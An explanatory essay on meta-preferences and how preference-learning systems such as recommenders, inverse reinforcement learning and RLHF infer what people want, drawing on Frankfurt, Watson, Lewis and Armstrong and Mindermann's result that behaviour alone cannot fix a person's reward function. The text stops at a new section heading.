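# Meta-preferences about how AI systems infer and combine what people want

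## What is a preference about how one's preferences are inferred?

A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, or about how other people and machines infer, weigh or change them. Someone who likes gambling but wishes they didn't has one. So does someone who thinks a shop should ignore the presents they buy when judging their taste. The idea comes from philosophy and economics, but it now has practical uses because much software works by estimating what people want. Recommender systems (the programs that pick the next video, song or news story) do this from clicks and viewing time, and companies train chatbots partly on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. Each of these systems needs a rule for inferring what people want from what they do or say, and people can have preferences about that rule.

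Suppose a woman watches short videos on her phone late at night, but when friends ask, she says she wants to read more. She also doesn't want the app to treat her late-night viewing as evidence of what she likes when she opens it at lunch.

At midnight she prefers one more video to putting the phone down, but she would also prefer reading two novels in a month to reading none. These are object-level preferences, meaning preferences about the world or one's own life, and they can conflict without involving any meta-preference. She may also wish she wanted the videos less. That is a second-order desire, meaning a desire about one of her own desires, and the philosopher Harry Frankfurt based an account of free will on desires of this kind. Her wish about how the app should interpret her is a procedural meta-preference, meaning a preference about the method a system uses to work out what she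 wants.

In her case the second-order desire and the procedural wish point the same way, so they are easy to confuse. A music listener can have the procedural wish without the second-order desire. For years Spotify's software treated everything a listener streamed as representative of that listener's taste. The engineer who describes this in Spotify's *Exclude from Your Taste Profile* (2023) played sleep music for more than 30% of their listening and got weekly recommendations full of drowsy piano, although by day they mostly played electronic dance music, funk and West African tracks. A listener like this can be content with the sleep music, plan to play it again tonight, and object only to what the software infers from it.

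Conversely, *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) describes the guilty pleasure, where someone enjoys a film but wishes they didn't. That person may be quite happy for a recommender to know about the taste and offer a similar film. Ashton and Franklin add that having a guilty pleasure doesn't imply wanting to be rid of it in future.

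In a short talk, *Meta-Preferences Are Weird*, Steiner lists three things we might mean when we say that a smoker wants to quit: the smoker would take a pill that ended the habit; has certain feelings and ways of talking about quitting; or, given the chance, would change an AI's code so that smoking did not count as one of their real preferences. Wanting the pill is a second-order desire, while wanting the code change is a procedural meta-preference, and a smoker could have either without the other. One who took the pill might still want the AI to know about the craving, so that it could help. People can also have preferences about how their tastes form, which Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) call preference-change preferences in *Recognising the importance of preference change*. For example, the woman might mind learning that the app had cultivated her taste for its videos, even if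 she had no objection to the taste.

A procedural wish usually needs more detail than the person who holds it has given. When Spotify's engineers built a button for excluding a playlist, they had to decide whether to ignore its songs everywhere or only when someone played them from that playlist, whether to ignore past plays as well as future ones, and whether to guess that the listener wanted similar music ignored too. They chose to ignore only plays from the playlist itself, both past and future, and not to guess about similar music. They still showed the excluded plays in some parts of the app, such as the list of recently played music, because they reasoned that these parts show facts rather than interpretations of anyone's taste. More than 20 million people had used the button by October 2023, and it now works for single tracks as well, according to Spotify's current help page, *Exclude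 a playlist or track from your taste profile*.

### What she does, what she says, what she would want on reflection

Economists use the term revealed preference for what a person's choices, taken at face value, suggest they want. The woman's revealed preference is for videos over novels, by a wide margin. Her stated preference, what she says she wants, is for reading. Neither is safe evidence alone. People misreport what they want, and the wording of a question can sway their answers. Choices depend on which options were available at the time, and they don't show why a person made them. A viewer may finish a video because they enjoy it, because it frightens them, or because they are checking whether it is true. Trattner (2026) points out in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* that watch time alone cannot reliably separate these motives.

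The woman's reflective preference is what she would want after thinking the matter over, usually with full information, freedom from pressure and enough time. Appealing to it doesn't settle the matter. Franklin and colleagues observe that these requirements are themselves meta-preferences, since some people feel that their true preferences show up in the more emotional and unguarded parts of life. Nobody knows in advance where the reflection would lead, either. The woman might conclude that reading matters more to her, or that two hours of nonsense is a fair end to a hard day and her talk of novels was mostly for show.

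### How preference learning works

In preference learning, a machine uses people's choices, ratings or words to estimate what they want. Most methods have two parts. The first is a reward function, initially unknown, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the person wants more. The second is a model of choice, which gives the probability that a person with a given reward function would act in a certain way. The machine then looks for the reward function under which the observed behaviour would have been likely.

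People are inconsistent, so a model in which they always take the best option would break down at the first odd choice. The usual remedy, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain, is a model of noisy choice called Boltzmann rationality, after a distribution in physics:

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

Here r(c) is the reward of option c, and the sum runs over every option c′ the person could have taken. The number β measures how reliably the person picks what is better for them. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows without limit, the probability that they choose the best option approaches 1.

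Suppose that in one month the app offers the woman 250 choices between a comedy clip and a talk about a novel, 200 of them late at night and 50 by day. She picks the clip 180 times at night and 15 times by day. If the designer sets β to 1 and uses all the choices, the best-fitting reward for the clip is about 1.27 higher than for the talk. If the designer leaves out the late-night choices, the reward for the talk is about 0.85 higher. The data determine only β multiplied by the gap, so setting β to 0.5 would double the gap. Her wish about the late-night viewing therefore determines which of the two the app infers she likes better.

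Inverse reinforcement learning extends this from single choices to whole courses of action. It infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well on it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats a demonstration as a choice among all the courses of action the person could have shown. It even treats switching a robot off as a choice, in which the person preferred what the robot had done so far, followed by standing still, to what it was about to do.

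For each kind of behaviour, the designer has to supply the set of options the person was choosing from and what Jeon and colleagues call a grounding, which translates the human act into outcomes that the reward function can score. They admit that an unstated set of options is risky, because the designer may get it wrong. If the app's designers count only videos as options, no amount of viewing can show how the woman ranks videos against the book on her bedside table.

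Chatbot developers usually infer preferences from comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains, engineers train a reward model to give the marked answer the higher score. They use the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Boltzmann formula with two options and β set to 1. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. RLHF is now one of several training stages, alongside training on problems with checkable answers, and AI systems supply some of the ratings. It remains a core part of how companies shape a chatbot's style and manner.

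### The procedural question already has an answer

The designer of any of these systems must decide how it will infer what people want. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) explains that a machine can learn preferences only if it has built-in assumptions about how they relate to what it observes. In one of that paper's experiments, most of the human subjects judged that a character preferred a vegetarian café, although they had seen the character go to a doughnut shop more often. They had taken into account how the character planned. A designer who simply counts visits makes a different assumption and would conclude that the character preferred the doughnut shop.

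Some of these decisions concern which moment to favour when a person's preferences change over time. According to work by Micah Carroll and colleagues, summarised in Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* (2026), inverse reinforcement learning favours the early preferences people show in demonstrations, RLHF favours later judgments made looking back on an interaction, and recommender systems favour engagement in the moment. For the woman, this could mean her habits in her first week with the app, her opinion the next morning, or what she engages with at midnight. She might have a view about which of these to trust, but that was already decided when the method was chosen.

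Much of what paid raters are meant to prefer is decided in their instructions. Lambert describes contracts under which AI companies and data vendors agree on long documents of priorities and corner cases. Lambert says it is still an open question whether raters then follow the instructions or their own values. Some early projects let raters mark on an eight-point scale how much better one answer was, but engineers reduced the mark to a win or loss before training. The reward model usually receives only a prompt, a winning answer and a losing one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating such records as ground truth, because raters make these judgments under instructions, in a cultural context and often under time pressure. A rater who would like their hurried judgments to count for less cannot record that in this format. Lambert mentions economists who think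 preferences are nearly impossible to measure because people have preferences about their own preferences and about each other's, and notes that RLHF does not reflect this view.

Companies do sometimes ask users, as Spotify does with its button. Ashton and Franklin suggested in 2022 that a recommender could show users what it had inferred, such as a taste for 1970s musicals, and treat the inference as an anomaly if the user disowned it. Instagram now has something similar. *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* describes a summary of the topics that shape a user's recommendations, with a way to ask for more or less of each. The feature has covered the whole app since June 2026. In October 2026 Facebook began to accept instructions in users' own words. Meta, which owns both, says it combines these instructions with its existing signals. Trattner asks what happens when an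 instruction conflicts with what the user does next, and the answer depends on how much weight the company gives to each.

The woman's wish is itself a preference, but it is about how much the other evidence of what she wants should count. If the app treats her request as one more data point beside 200 late-night choices, the choices outweigh it, and the app in effect refuses the request while appearing to take it into account. Jeon and colleagues do allow a machine to learn from a person's choice between kinds of feedback, such as correcting a robot by hand when they could have switched it off. But the designer also has to supply a separate β and grounding for that choice.

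### One person's conflicts and many people's

Synthesis combines one person's partial and conflicting preferences into a single ranking or reward function, while aggregation combines different people's preferences into one collective choice. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a formal procedure for synthesis. In his note *Combining individual preference utility functions*, he turns to aggregation only after the work on a single human is done. He sees a difficulty with the obvious next step, weighting each person's preferences by their intensity and adding them up, because many people have preferences about how others should live.

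In practice the two get mixed. Spotify found that some listeners' odd profiles came from shared accounts. If the woman's teenage son borrows her phone, the app may mistake a disagreement between two people for a conflict within one. RLHF has the same problem on a larger scale. When answer A beats answer B in one record and loses to it in another, the records could come from one rater who wavered or two who disagree, and the standard reward model fits one score to both records. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), pooling many people's comparisons does not recover a neutral "human preference". The score depends on which raters and comparisons the engineers sampled and which model and training objective they chose. Together, these choices amount to a hidden rule for combining preferences.

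The difference matters for meta-preferences because it affects who can settle the conflict. The woman can say which of her own inclinations she would like an app to act on, and if she is wrong, most of the harm falls on her. She has no such authority over her son's taste in videos, and he has none over hers. A rule for combining their tastes needs a justification that both could accept, and neither one's second-order desires can provide it.

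## What authority do desires about desires have?

The woman with the video app wishes she wanted the videos less. Anyone trying to give her what she wants has to decide whether to follow that wish or the craving. Most people would side with the wish, since she formed it by thinking about the craving, while the craving came at midnight without any reflection. Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" gives the classic account of why this might be right. Watson (1982) reprinted it in *Free Will* alongside one of the best-known criticisms of it.

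### Frankfurt's three addicts

Frankfurt asked what makes someone a person. Many animals have desires, and some seem to deliberate, but he thought that only humans also have second-order desires. He used "will" to mean the desire that actually moves a person to act, or would move them if they acted. Someone has a second-order volition when they want a particular desire to be their will.

To show the difference, he imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and thinks he would help them better if he knew what the craving felt like. The doctor wants to want the drug, but he doesn't want to take it, and he might even make sure he couldn't get any. He has a second-order desire but no second-order volition. In the same way, the woman might wish that novels tempted her as they tempt her friends, without wanting to spend her evenings on them. If the app responded by replacing her videos with talks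 about novels, its designers would have misunderstood her.

Frankfurt compares three addicts who have the same physical addiction and can't resist it. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to win, though it never does. The wanton addict may have the same two desires, but he doesn't care which one he acts on. "Wanton" is Frankfurt's word for any creature without second-order volitions, which includes animals, small children and perhaps some adults. A wanton can still be clever about getting what it wants. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction, and if the craving faded he would try to bring it back.

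According to Frankfurt, the unwilling addict identifies himself with the desire to refrain by forming a second-order volition in its favour. He makes that desire "more truly his own", so he can meaningfully say that the force making him take the drug is not his. The willing addict can't say this, and his will isn't free, because he would take the drug whatever he wanted his will to be. But he takes it freely, and may be responsible for taking it, because the craving is the will he wants.

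Frankfurt's claim is about which desires belong to a person. He doesn't say that second-order volitions are wise, and in a footnote he allows that people may form them capriciously, without serious thought and on any basis at all. The unwilling addict's wish is his own even if he has a silly reason for it. Frankfurt's essay leaves open whether a doctor, a friend or an app should act on that wish because it is his own.

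Zürcher, Elger and Trachsel (2019), in *The notion of free will and its ethical relevance for decision-making capacity*, propose that doctors consider whether a patient has free will in Frankfurt's sense when they judge whether the patient is able to consent to treatment. They compare a prisoner, who can form desires freely but act on few of them, with a billionaire in an episode of mania who can't resist any impulse to buy a yacht. The billionaire can do almost anything he wants, but he lacks this kind of free will.

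### Preferences among preferences

The philosopher and decision theorist Richard Jeffrey gave the idea a formal notation in "Preference among Preferences" (1974). He let preferences hold between sentences, including sentences that describe preferences. Let S stand for "I smoke" and ¬S for "I don't smoke". A reluctant smoker prefers smoking to not smoking:

S pref ¬S

The same smoker would rather have the opposite preference:

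(¬S pref S) pref (S pref ¬S)

This is not a contradiction, because smoking and not smoking are behaviors, while preferring one to the other is a state of mind.

The notation doesn't show why the smoker would rather have a different preference, though, and the reason matters. Suppose someone offers £1,000 to anybody who acquires a taste for opera. A football fan might well prefer to prefer opera for the money, but it would be odd to conclude that the fan really values opera.

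Decision theorists usually treat a preference as a ranking that takes everything into account. This makes it puzzling that the smoker wants to lose the preference for smoking. If the smoker has already weighed the cough, the cost and the shame and still prefers to smoke, that preference leads to the outcome the smoker ranks higher. Either the preference doesn't take everything into account, or the wish to lose it is about something other than smoking, such as the unpleasantness of craving cigarettes.

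In papers from 1974 and 1977, the economist Amartya Sen discussed meta-rankings, which rank the different orders in which a person might place their options. Suppose the woman can spend an evening on a novel, videos or an early night, which gives six possible orders. Her behaviour fits "videos, early night, novel". She may think that "novel, early night, videos" would be the best of the six to have, and have no opinion about how some of the other four compare. Four options have 24 possible orders and ten have more than 3.6 million, so nobody could give a complete meta-ranking for ordinary life.

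Sen used meta-rankings mainly in ethics. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does. Both therefore confess, and both serve longer than if they had kept quiet. If each behaved as though he mainly wanted to spare the other, both would keep quiet, and each would do better even by his own selfish ranking. A moral meta-ranking might therefore place the considerate ranking above the selfish one. Its authority would come from the moral reasoning behind it rather than from its form, since a meta-ranking based on vanity would have the same form.

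### Lewis on valuing

David Lewis tied value much more closely to second-order desires. *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1989) defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. To value something, on this account, is to desire to desire it. An addict who desires a high but wishes he didn't desire it does not value it. If he desires to desire a clear head, he values a clear head. A third-order desire is then a desire to value something, and a person can have one without yet valuing it.

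Lewis had argued in earlier work that beliefs about the good can't do the job of desires, which counts against the perhaps more natural view that valuing something means believing it is good. His reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis*, was that people revise beliefs and desires in different ways. Suppose, for example, that the strength of someone's desire for an outcome always equals the probability they give to its being good. Learning that the outcome has happened shouldn't change how desirable they find it, so the probability that it is good must be the same whether or not they suppose that it happens.

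Suppose someone thinks an outcome has a one-half chance of happening and, independently, a one-half chance of being good. A reliable friend then tells them that at least one of these is true. The probability that the outcome is good rises to two thirds, but the probability that it is good if it happens is still one half. These two probabilities were equal before the news and now differ, so the desire can't simply have been the belief that the outcome is good.

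Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, quotes Lewis's label for his position, "subjectivism with bells and whistles". What a person correctly calls good depends on the attitudes they would have under ideal conditions, not the ones they currently have, so someone can value a thing that isn't a value. Lewis admits that his theory still comes "too close for comfort" to implying that different things would have been values if our dispositions had been different.

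### One more desire?

If value depends on attitudes, we still need a reason to favour attitudes at one level over those at another. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, argues that the level alone isn't such a reason. He asks whether someone could be a wanton about their second-order desires. The woman wishes she wanted the videos less, but suppose she also wishes she could enjoy them without fretting. These second-order desires conflict, and she might not care which wins. Watson says that to bring such desires into a conflict is "just to increase the number of contenders". A third-order desire wouldn't help, since she might not care whether that one wins either.

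Frankfurt anticipated this problem in 1971. He wrote that nothing except common sense and "a saving fatigue" prevents a person from asking at ever higher levels whether they want the desires they have. He answered that a person can end the series by committing themselves decisively to one of their desires. The commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels and leaves no further questions to ask about them.

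Watson finds this unconvincing. If a decisive commitment is just a refusal to form desires of a still higher order, it is arbitrary. If it is something more, then the authority comes from the commitment, and people can commit themselves to a course of action without forming any desire about their desires.

Frankfurt developed the idea further in "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), according to Smith and Sayre-McCord's *Desires and Beliefs* (2014). He compares making a decision to doing arithmetic. Someone who has added up a column of figures can check the answer, and then check the check. They may stop out of boredom, but stopping isn't arbitrary if they do it because they are confident that further checking would give the same result. Likewise, a commitment is decisive if the person makes it believing that no further accurate inquiry would change their mind. Zürcher and colleagues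 describe a wholehearted person as someone who finds their motives in harmony, with none of them moving the person against their will.

Frankfurt gave a different answer in "The Faintest Passion" (1992), where he described being satisfied with a desire as having no tendency to resist or change it. Satisfaction is an absence of restlessness rather than a further attitude, so it doesn't need another attitude to support it.

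These replies do stop the regress, but they give up a good deal of the original idea, because the authority now comes from confidence or from peace of mind. People can be confident because they have never met a good argument against their view, and they can stop resisting a desire because they are worn out. Norris (2010), in *Frankfurt on Second-Order Desires and the Concept of a Person*, concludes that Frankfurt never meets the standard objection to ascending levels. Watson's point against levels as such seems right, even if being wholehearted is worth something. (A similar regress threatens when someone asks which procedure should choose the procedure for inferring preferences.)

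Watson replaces the distinction between levels of desire with one between valuing and desiring. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash the racquet into his opponent's face, yet see no good at all in doing so. A person's values are the principles and ends that they would set out, in a cool and honest moment, as making for a good and defensible life. Watson thinks that people usually ask first what is worth doing, and only then, if at all, which of their desires they want to act on. If the woman judges that reading is the better use of her evening, she will also want her desire to read to win, and this second-order volition matters because of that judgment.

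Lewis's argument about belief and desire is a problem for part of Watson's view, since Watson also writes that to think a thing good is at the same time to desire it. But Watson doesn't need an exact match between thinking a thing good and desiring it, because he assumes throughout that what people value can differ from what moves them.

Watson also notes that an attitude can sound like a principle without being one of the person's values. Someone who grew up believing that divorce is wicked may feel guilty at the thought of it while seeing no justification for staying married. Watson classes this aversion with hunger and anger because it persists whatever the person judges.

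In other cases it is harder to separate upbringing from judgment. In the introduction to his 1982 collection, Watson objects that Frankfurt's account can't deal with the citizens of *Brave New World*, whose society conditions them to want the lives they have. These citizens might have second-order volitions and act on them successfully. Watson adds in a footnote that the objection applies equally to his own essay. The principles a citizen states in a cool and honest moment could also be the result of conditioning.

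### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck grows up in a slave-owning town and travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim is stealing from Jim's owner. He sets off in a canoe to report Jim, meets two men hunting for runaways, and can't go through with it. He tells them that the man on his raft is white, then scolds himself for being weak. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett brought the episode into moral philosophy in 1974, as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality.

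Huck Finn is an awkward case for Frankfurt. In Frankfurt's essay, people who are moved by kindness when they intend to be nasty are acting against their higher-order desires. If Huck wants his sense of duty to win, he is like the unwilling addict, with kindness as the addiction, and his loyalty to the law of slavery is more truly his own than his sympathy for Jim. Frankfurt could reply that Huck is conflicted and has no settled second-order volition. But on Frankfurt's account, someone whose conflict is severe enough is a helpless bystander to whatever moves him, which doesn't give Huck credit for his kindness either.

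Nomy Arpaly argues in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) that Huck does deserve credit. On the raft he has come to see Jim as a person much like himself, and this stops him from turning Jim in, though he would never offer it as a reason. Unlike his principle, his sympathy responds to what makes it right to help Jim.

Arpaly's later work also emphasizes what a person cares about. People sometimes excuse someone who acted under duress by saying that they would have done the same. In *Merit, Meaning, and Human Bondage*, Arpaly (2011) takes this to mean that anyone fairly decent, with a reasonable concern for the good and the right, would have done it too. A person can show that kind of concern through an impulse they are ashamed of.

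The philosopher Scanlon suggests that desires may be truly part of us because of their role in our lives or their relation to our other desires, and not because we freely adopted them. This also fits Huck. His sympathy is hardly alien to him, even though he didn't choose it and his conscience condemns it, because it grew out of a friendship that has become a large part of his life.

A person's reflective condemnation of a desire can therefore be worse than the desire, but that doesn't mean other people should ignore such condemnations. One reason nobody wants to help Huck obey his conscience is that doing so would harm Jim. A better test is a case where only the person himself stands to be harmed, such as Watson's example of a man who thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil. Many readers will think the inclinations healthier than the belief, but a friend who acted on that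 opinion would be overruling the man's considered view of his own life. We can be sure Huck's conscience is wrong because we know that slavery was evil, but nobody has that kind of certainty about videos and novels.

### How much should the wish count?

Frankfurt's original theory suggests that a second-order volition shouldn't be added together with the cravings. If the woman has sided decisively with reading, her 200 late-night choices show only how strong the other desire is, and someone who followed Frankfurt would discount them even if there were 2,000. But they would first have to find out whether she wants to act on her desire to read and whether her mind is made up, because the wish doesn't settle anything if she is still undecided.

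Jeffrey's notation and Sen's meta-rankings are good for recording what a person thinks about her preferences. Neither provides a way to weigh a preference about how she spends her evenings against a preference about her preferences. A designer who used them would have to add a rule, such as always acting on the preference ordering she ranks highest, and justify it on other grounds.

On Lewis's definition, the wish shows what she values, so a helper serving her present values would follow it. A helper who cared about what is actually valuable would also have to ask whether she would still have the wish under ideal conditions, and decide which conditions are ideal.

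On Watson's view, her reasons matter. Suppose she says a novel stays with her for weeks but she can't remember yesterday's videos. That is a judgment about what is worth doing, and it would count just as much if she had never mentioned her desires. If she can say only that she feels she ought to be a reader, the wish may be closer to the guilt about divorce. Someone influenced by Arpaly would also ask why she watches the videos. She might watch the comedy clips for company when she is lonely, and be ashamed of needing it. On either view, a helper would need to know something about her life that a count of clips and talks doesn't provide.

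It may also matter how long she has lived by the wish. Wittmann, Montemayor and Dorato (2025), in *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain*, defend Frankfurt-style second-order desires but treat free will as a disposition that people build through practice and have in different degrees. They borrow Aristotle's example of someone who becomes braver by repeatedly acting bravely. If they are right, one bad night or one sincere remark to a friend is poor evidence of how well established the woman's wish is. The wish would have a better claim to authority if she had acted on it, with lapses, for six months.

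These arguments concern which of the woman's desires is really hers, or shows what she values. A procedural meta-preference doesn't have to involve that question. The Spotify listener who asks the software to ignore the sleep music is making a request about how others should treat them, rather like asking people not to read their letters. We don't usually ask whether such a request comes from someone's deepest self before respecting it. Watson's objection doesn't apply here, because the listener never claimed that one desire outranks another. The woman, too, could be wrong about which of her desires is most truly her own and still be entitled to tell the app to ignore what she does at midnight.

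## Why can behaviour alone not show which inference method is right?

The woman may be entitled to have the app ignore her midnight viewing, whatever it reveals about her. But suppose the app's designers want to know whether her late-night choices show what she likes or only what she gives in to. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that no amount of viewing history could settle this, because very different accounts of what a person wants can fit everything she does.

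### Three explanations of the same choice

Armstrong and Mindermann explain a person's behaviour with a reward function, R, and a planner, p. The planner turns a reward function into actions, and it includes all of the person's good sense, habits and biases. Her policy, π, is what she would do in every situation. A planner and a reward function are compatible with her behaviour if together they produce that policy, so that p(R) = π. The machine can observe π, but it has to infer R.

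Suppose the woman always picks the comedy clip over the talk about a novel at midnight. At least three pairs are compatible with this:

| Explanation | Reward for clip | Reward for talk | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the higher reward |
| Contrary | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lower reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Takes the clip, whatever the rewards are |

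All three explanations predict her choice perfectly every night. But an app choosing for her should play the clip if the rational explanation is true and the talk if the contrary one is, and it could play either if she is indifferent. Her friends would probably reject all three. They might say that she gets more out of the talk but takes whatever needs less attention when she is tired, which also fits her choices.

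Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce the same policy whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function.

The Boltzmann model has a version of the same problem. The data determine only the product of β and the reward gap, so reversing the sign of both leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The woman's 250 choices fit a reward gap of 1.27 in favour of the clip with β = 1 just as well as the same gap in favour of the talk with β = −1. Designers avoid this by requiring β to be positive. This assumes that people tend to choose what they want, which is sensible but can't be supported by her viewing record.

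### Why more data and simpler explanations don't help

Some ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are harmless. Adding 5 to every reward, for instance, doesn't change which option is best. More observation can remove others. If the app has only ever offered videos, its designers could learn something by offering her a book. More observation can't remove the ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because they assume from the start that the machine has an exact description of what the person would do in every situation.

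The mistake could lead to large regret, which is the gap between the reward a person could have had and the reward they get. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Everitt and colleagues showing that, whatever a machine does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible. If the clip and the talk can each be worth anything from −1 to 1, the worst mistake loses the woman 2 points. An app that knew nothing about her rewards could toss a coin, but she could still lose 1 point on average.

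Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation, is little help in choosing between these three, because all are about as short as an explanation can be. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Any pair that explains the woman's behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce it, so no pair can be much shorter than the policy itself. The indifferent explanation is just the policy plus a reward of zero. The rational one, in its general form, gives a reward of 1 to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and then has her choose the highest reward. The contrary one looks contrived, but it only adds two minus signs to the rational one.

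The friends' explanation is probably longer. It has to include how, how much and when tiredness affects her, and a full version would need the same detail for every other bias. One study found that the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete planner would have to include that difference. People also disagree about how to explain behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They only conjecture that reasonable explanations are more complex than the three simple ones, and their arguments are mostly qualitative.

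Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity still can't pick out the right answer. Every pair has a mirror image, with the rewards reversed and a planner that reverses them back before using them. The mirror image of the friends' explanation is only slightly longer than the original, and it implies that she wants the opposite of what they think. (Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the friends' explanation was a single character. But they would have to know the right answer already to do that.)

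Physicists also face rival theories that fit the same data, a comparison Armstrong considers in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*. If two physical theories make exactly the same predictions, no experiment can separate them, but a physicist can use either one. The app can't treat the two accounts of the woman's preferences as interchangeable, because it chooses what to show her as well as predicting what she will do, and the two accounts lead to different choices.

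### The assumptions people already make

People judge what others want all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, which concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They compare their result to David Hume's point that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be without some further premise.

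Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman had already written some of these assumptions into a program two years earlier, in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, the paper with the doughnut shop. Their program can model people who have false beliefs or discount the future hyperbolically. In a simple version of hyperbolic discounting, a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + d) of its full value. Someone who discounts like this takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 is worth only $55 to them today. If the same two sums are 30 and 31 days away, they prefer to wait for the $110, but on the thirtieth day they change their mind and take the $100.

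Evans and colleagues imagine two people who both prefer a vegetarian café. Alice doesn't foresee that she will change her mind, so she takes the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, and goes into the shop. Beth foresees that she would do the same, so she takes a longer route to avoid it. A program that allows for hyperbolic discounting can treat Beth's detour as evidence about both her tastes and her weakness to temptation.

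Given a character who went to the doughnut shop twice and the café once, the program calculated a 59% probability that the character preferred the café. A version without the bias inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the café visit as noise. Only a narrow majority of human subjects agreed with the program (54% of 50 people, with a margin of error of 7 points), so opinion may have been evenly split. Another experiment gives better evidence that people reason this way. Its 120 subjects had already seen the character go to the café twice, and they gave their highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it.

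These results suggest that the program's inferences from simple behaviour roughly match people's. They can't show that people's inferences are correct, and Evans and colleagues wanted later researchers to find a standard other than human judgment. They also had to define a preference, and chose the value a person gives to each meal before any discounting. This definition favours what the person wants when planning the trip over what they want when standing outside the doughnut shop. That seems reasonable, but it is the same choice as the one between the woman's plans and her midnight cravings, and the researchers made it before giving the program any data.

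Later researchers tried to have machines learn people's biases instead of assuming them. Rohin Shah and three colleagues published one such attempt in 2019, which Shah discussed on the podcast AXRP in 2020. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that Shah's team concluded the approach had significant practical difficulties. The theorem also still applies, because the machine needs a starting point, such as the assumption that people are close to rational or a set of cases where someone has already labelled the rewards.

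Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone will ever have a fully accurate model of how people choose, so they ask how wrong a model can be before it leads to bad inferences. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model caused large errors in the inferred reward, and a more accurate model reduced them. Better psychology can therefore help designers estimate how strongly tiredness affects what the woman watches, once they have decided to treat that effect as a bias.

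Knowing what kind of bias a person has may still not be enough. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, describe someone who is thinking of joining a gym. Joining costs 1 point, exercising costs 16, and the benefits afterwards are worth 30. With hyperbolic discounting, the plan looks worthwhile from home:

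−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

Once the person is at the gym, the fee is in the past and the effort is immediate:

−16 + 30/2 = −1

So they go home. Skalse and Abate prove that for people who discount in this way, behaviour generally doesn't contain enough information about the rewards to identify the best course of action. They also point out that "best" has become ambiguous. At home the person thinks it is best to exercise, but at the gym they think it is best to leave, so a designer has to decide which view counts.

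### Can she tell the app which assumption to make?

The designers could ask the woman herself. Suppose the app has a button labelled "ignore what I watch after eleven", and she presses it. She seems to have given the designers the information they were missing, which is how they should interpret her behaviour.

But pressing a button is also behaviour. If she is rational, she pressed it because she wants the app to ignore her late-night viewing. If she is contrary, she pressed it because she wants the viewing to count. If she is indifferent, she has no preference either way and simply presses buttons like that one. The designers could ask whether she meant it, but her answer would need interpreting too. Her policy includes everything she would ever press, say or write, so the theorem covers all of it.

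Nobody would take the contrary reading seriously, but some ordinary readings also conflict. She may want to break the habit, or only to keep the clips off her screen at lunch, when colleagues can see it. Perhaps a friend had just teased her. A few questions would probably clear this up, provided the designers assume that she understands them and answers honestly.

At least one assumption therefore has to come from outside the behaviour. It could be a modest one, such as that someone's explicit instruction about how to interpret them means what most speakers of their language would take it to mean. Armstrong argues in *normative assumptions need not be complex* that simple assumptions can be enough to single out a reasonable reward function. If the app assumed that instructions have their ordinary meaning, the woman could decide much of what the designers would otherwise have decided for her,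 such as which hours count and whether her opinion the next morning should outrank her clicks. But her meta-preferences couldn't replace the assumption the app needs to understand them.

Armstrong and Mindermann warn against simply adopting people's own assessments of how rational they are. These assessments can change with the order of the questions, and people are often blind to their own biases. In one study, the psychologists Slovic and Tversky argued with subjects about which answer to a puzzle about gambles was rational, and some subjects changed their minds. This is a good reason to be careful if the woman says her midnight choices are irrational, though it matters less if she only asks the app to ignore them.

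### Looking inside the head

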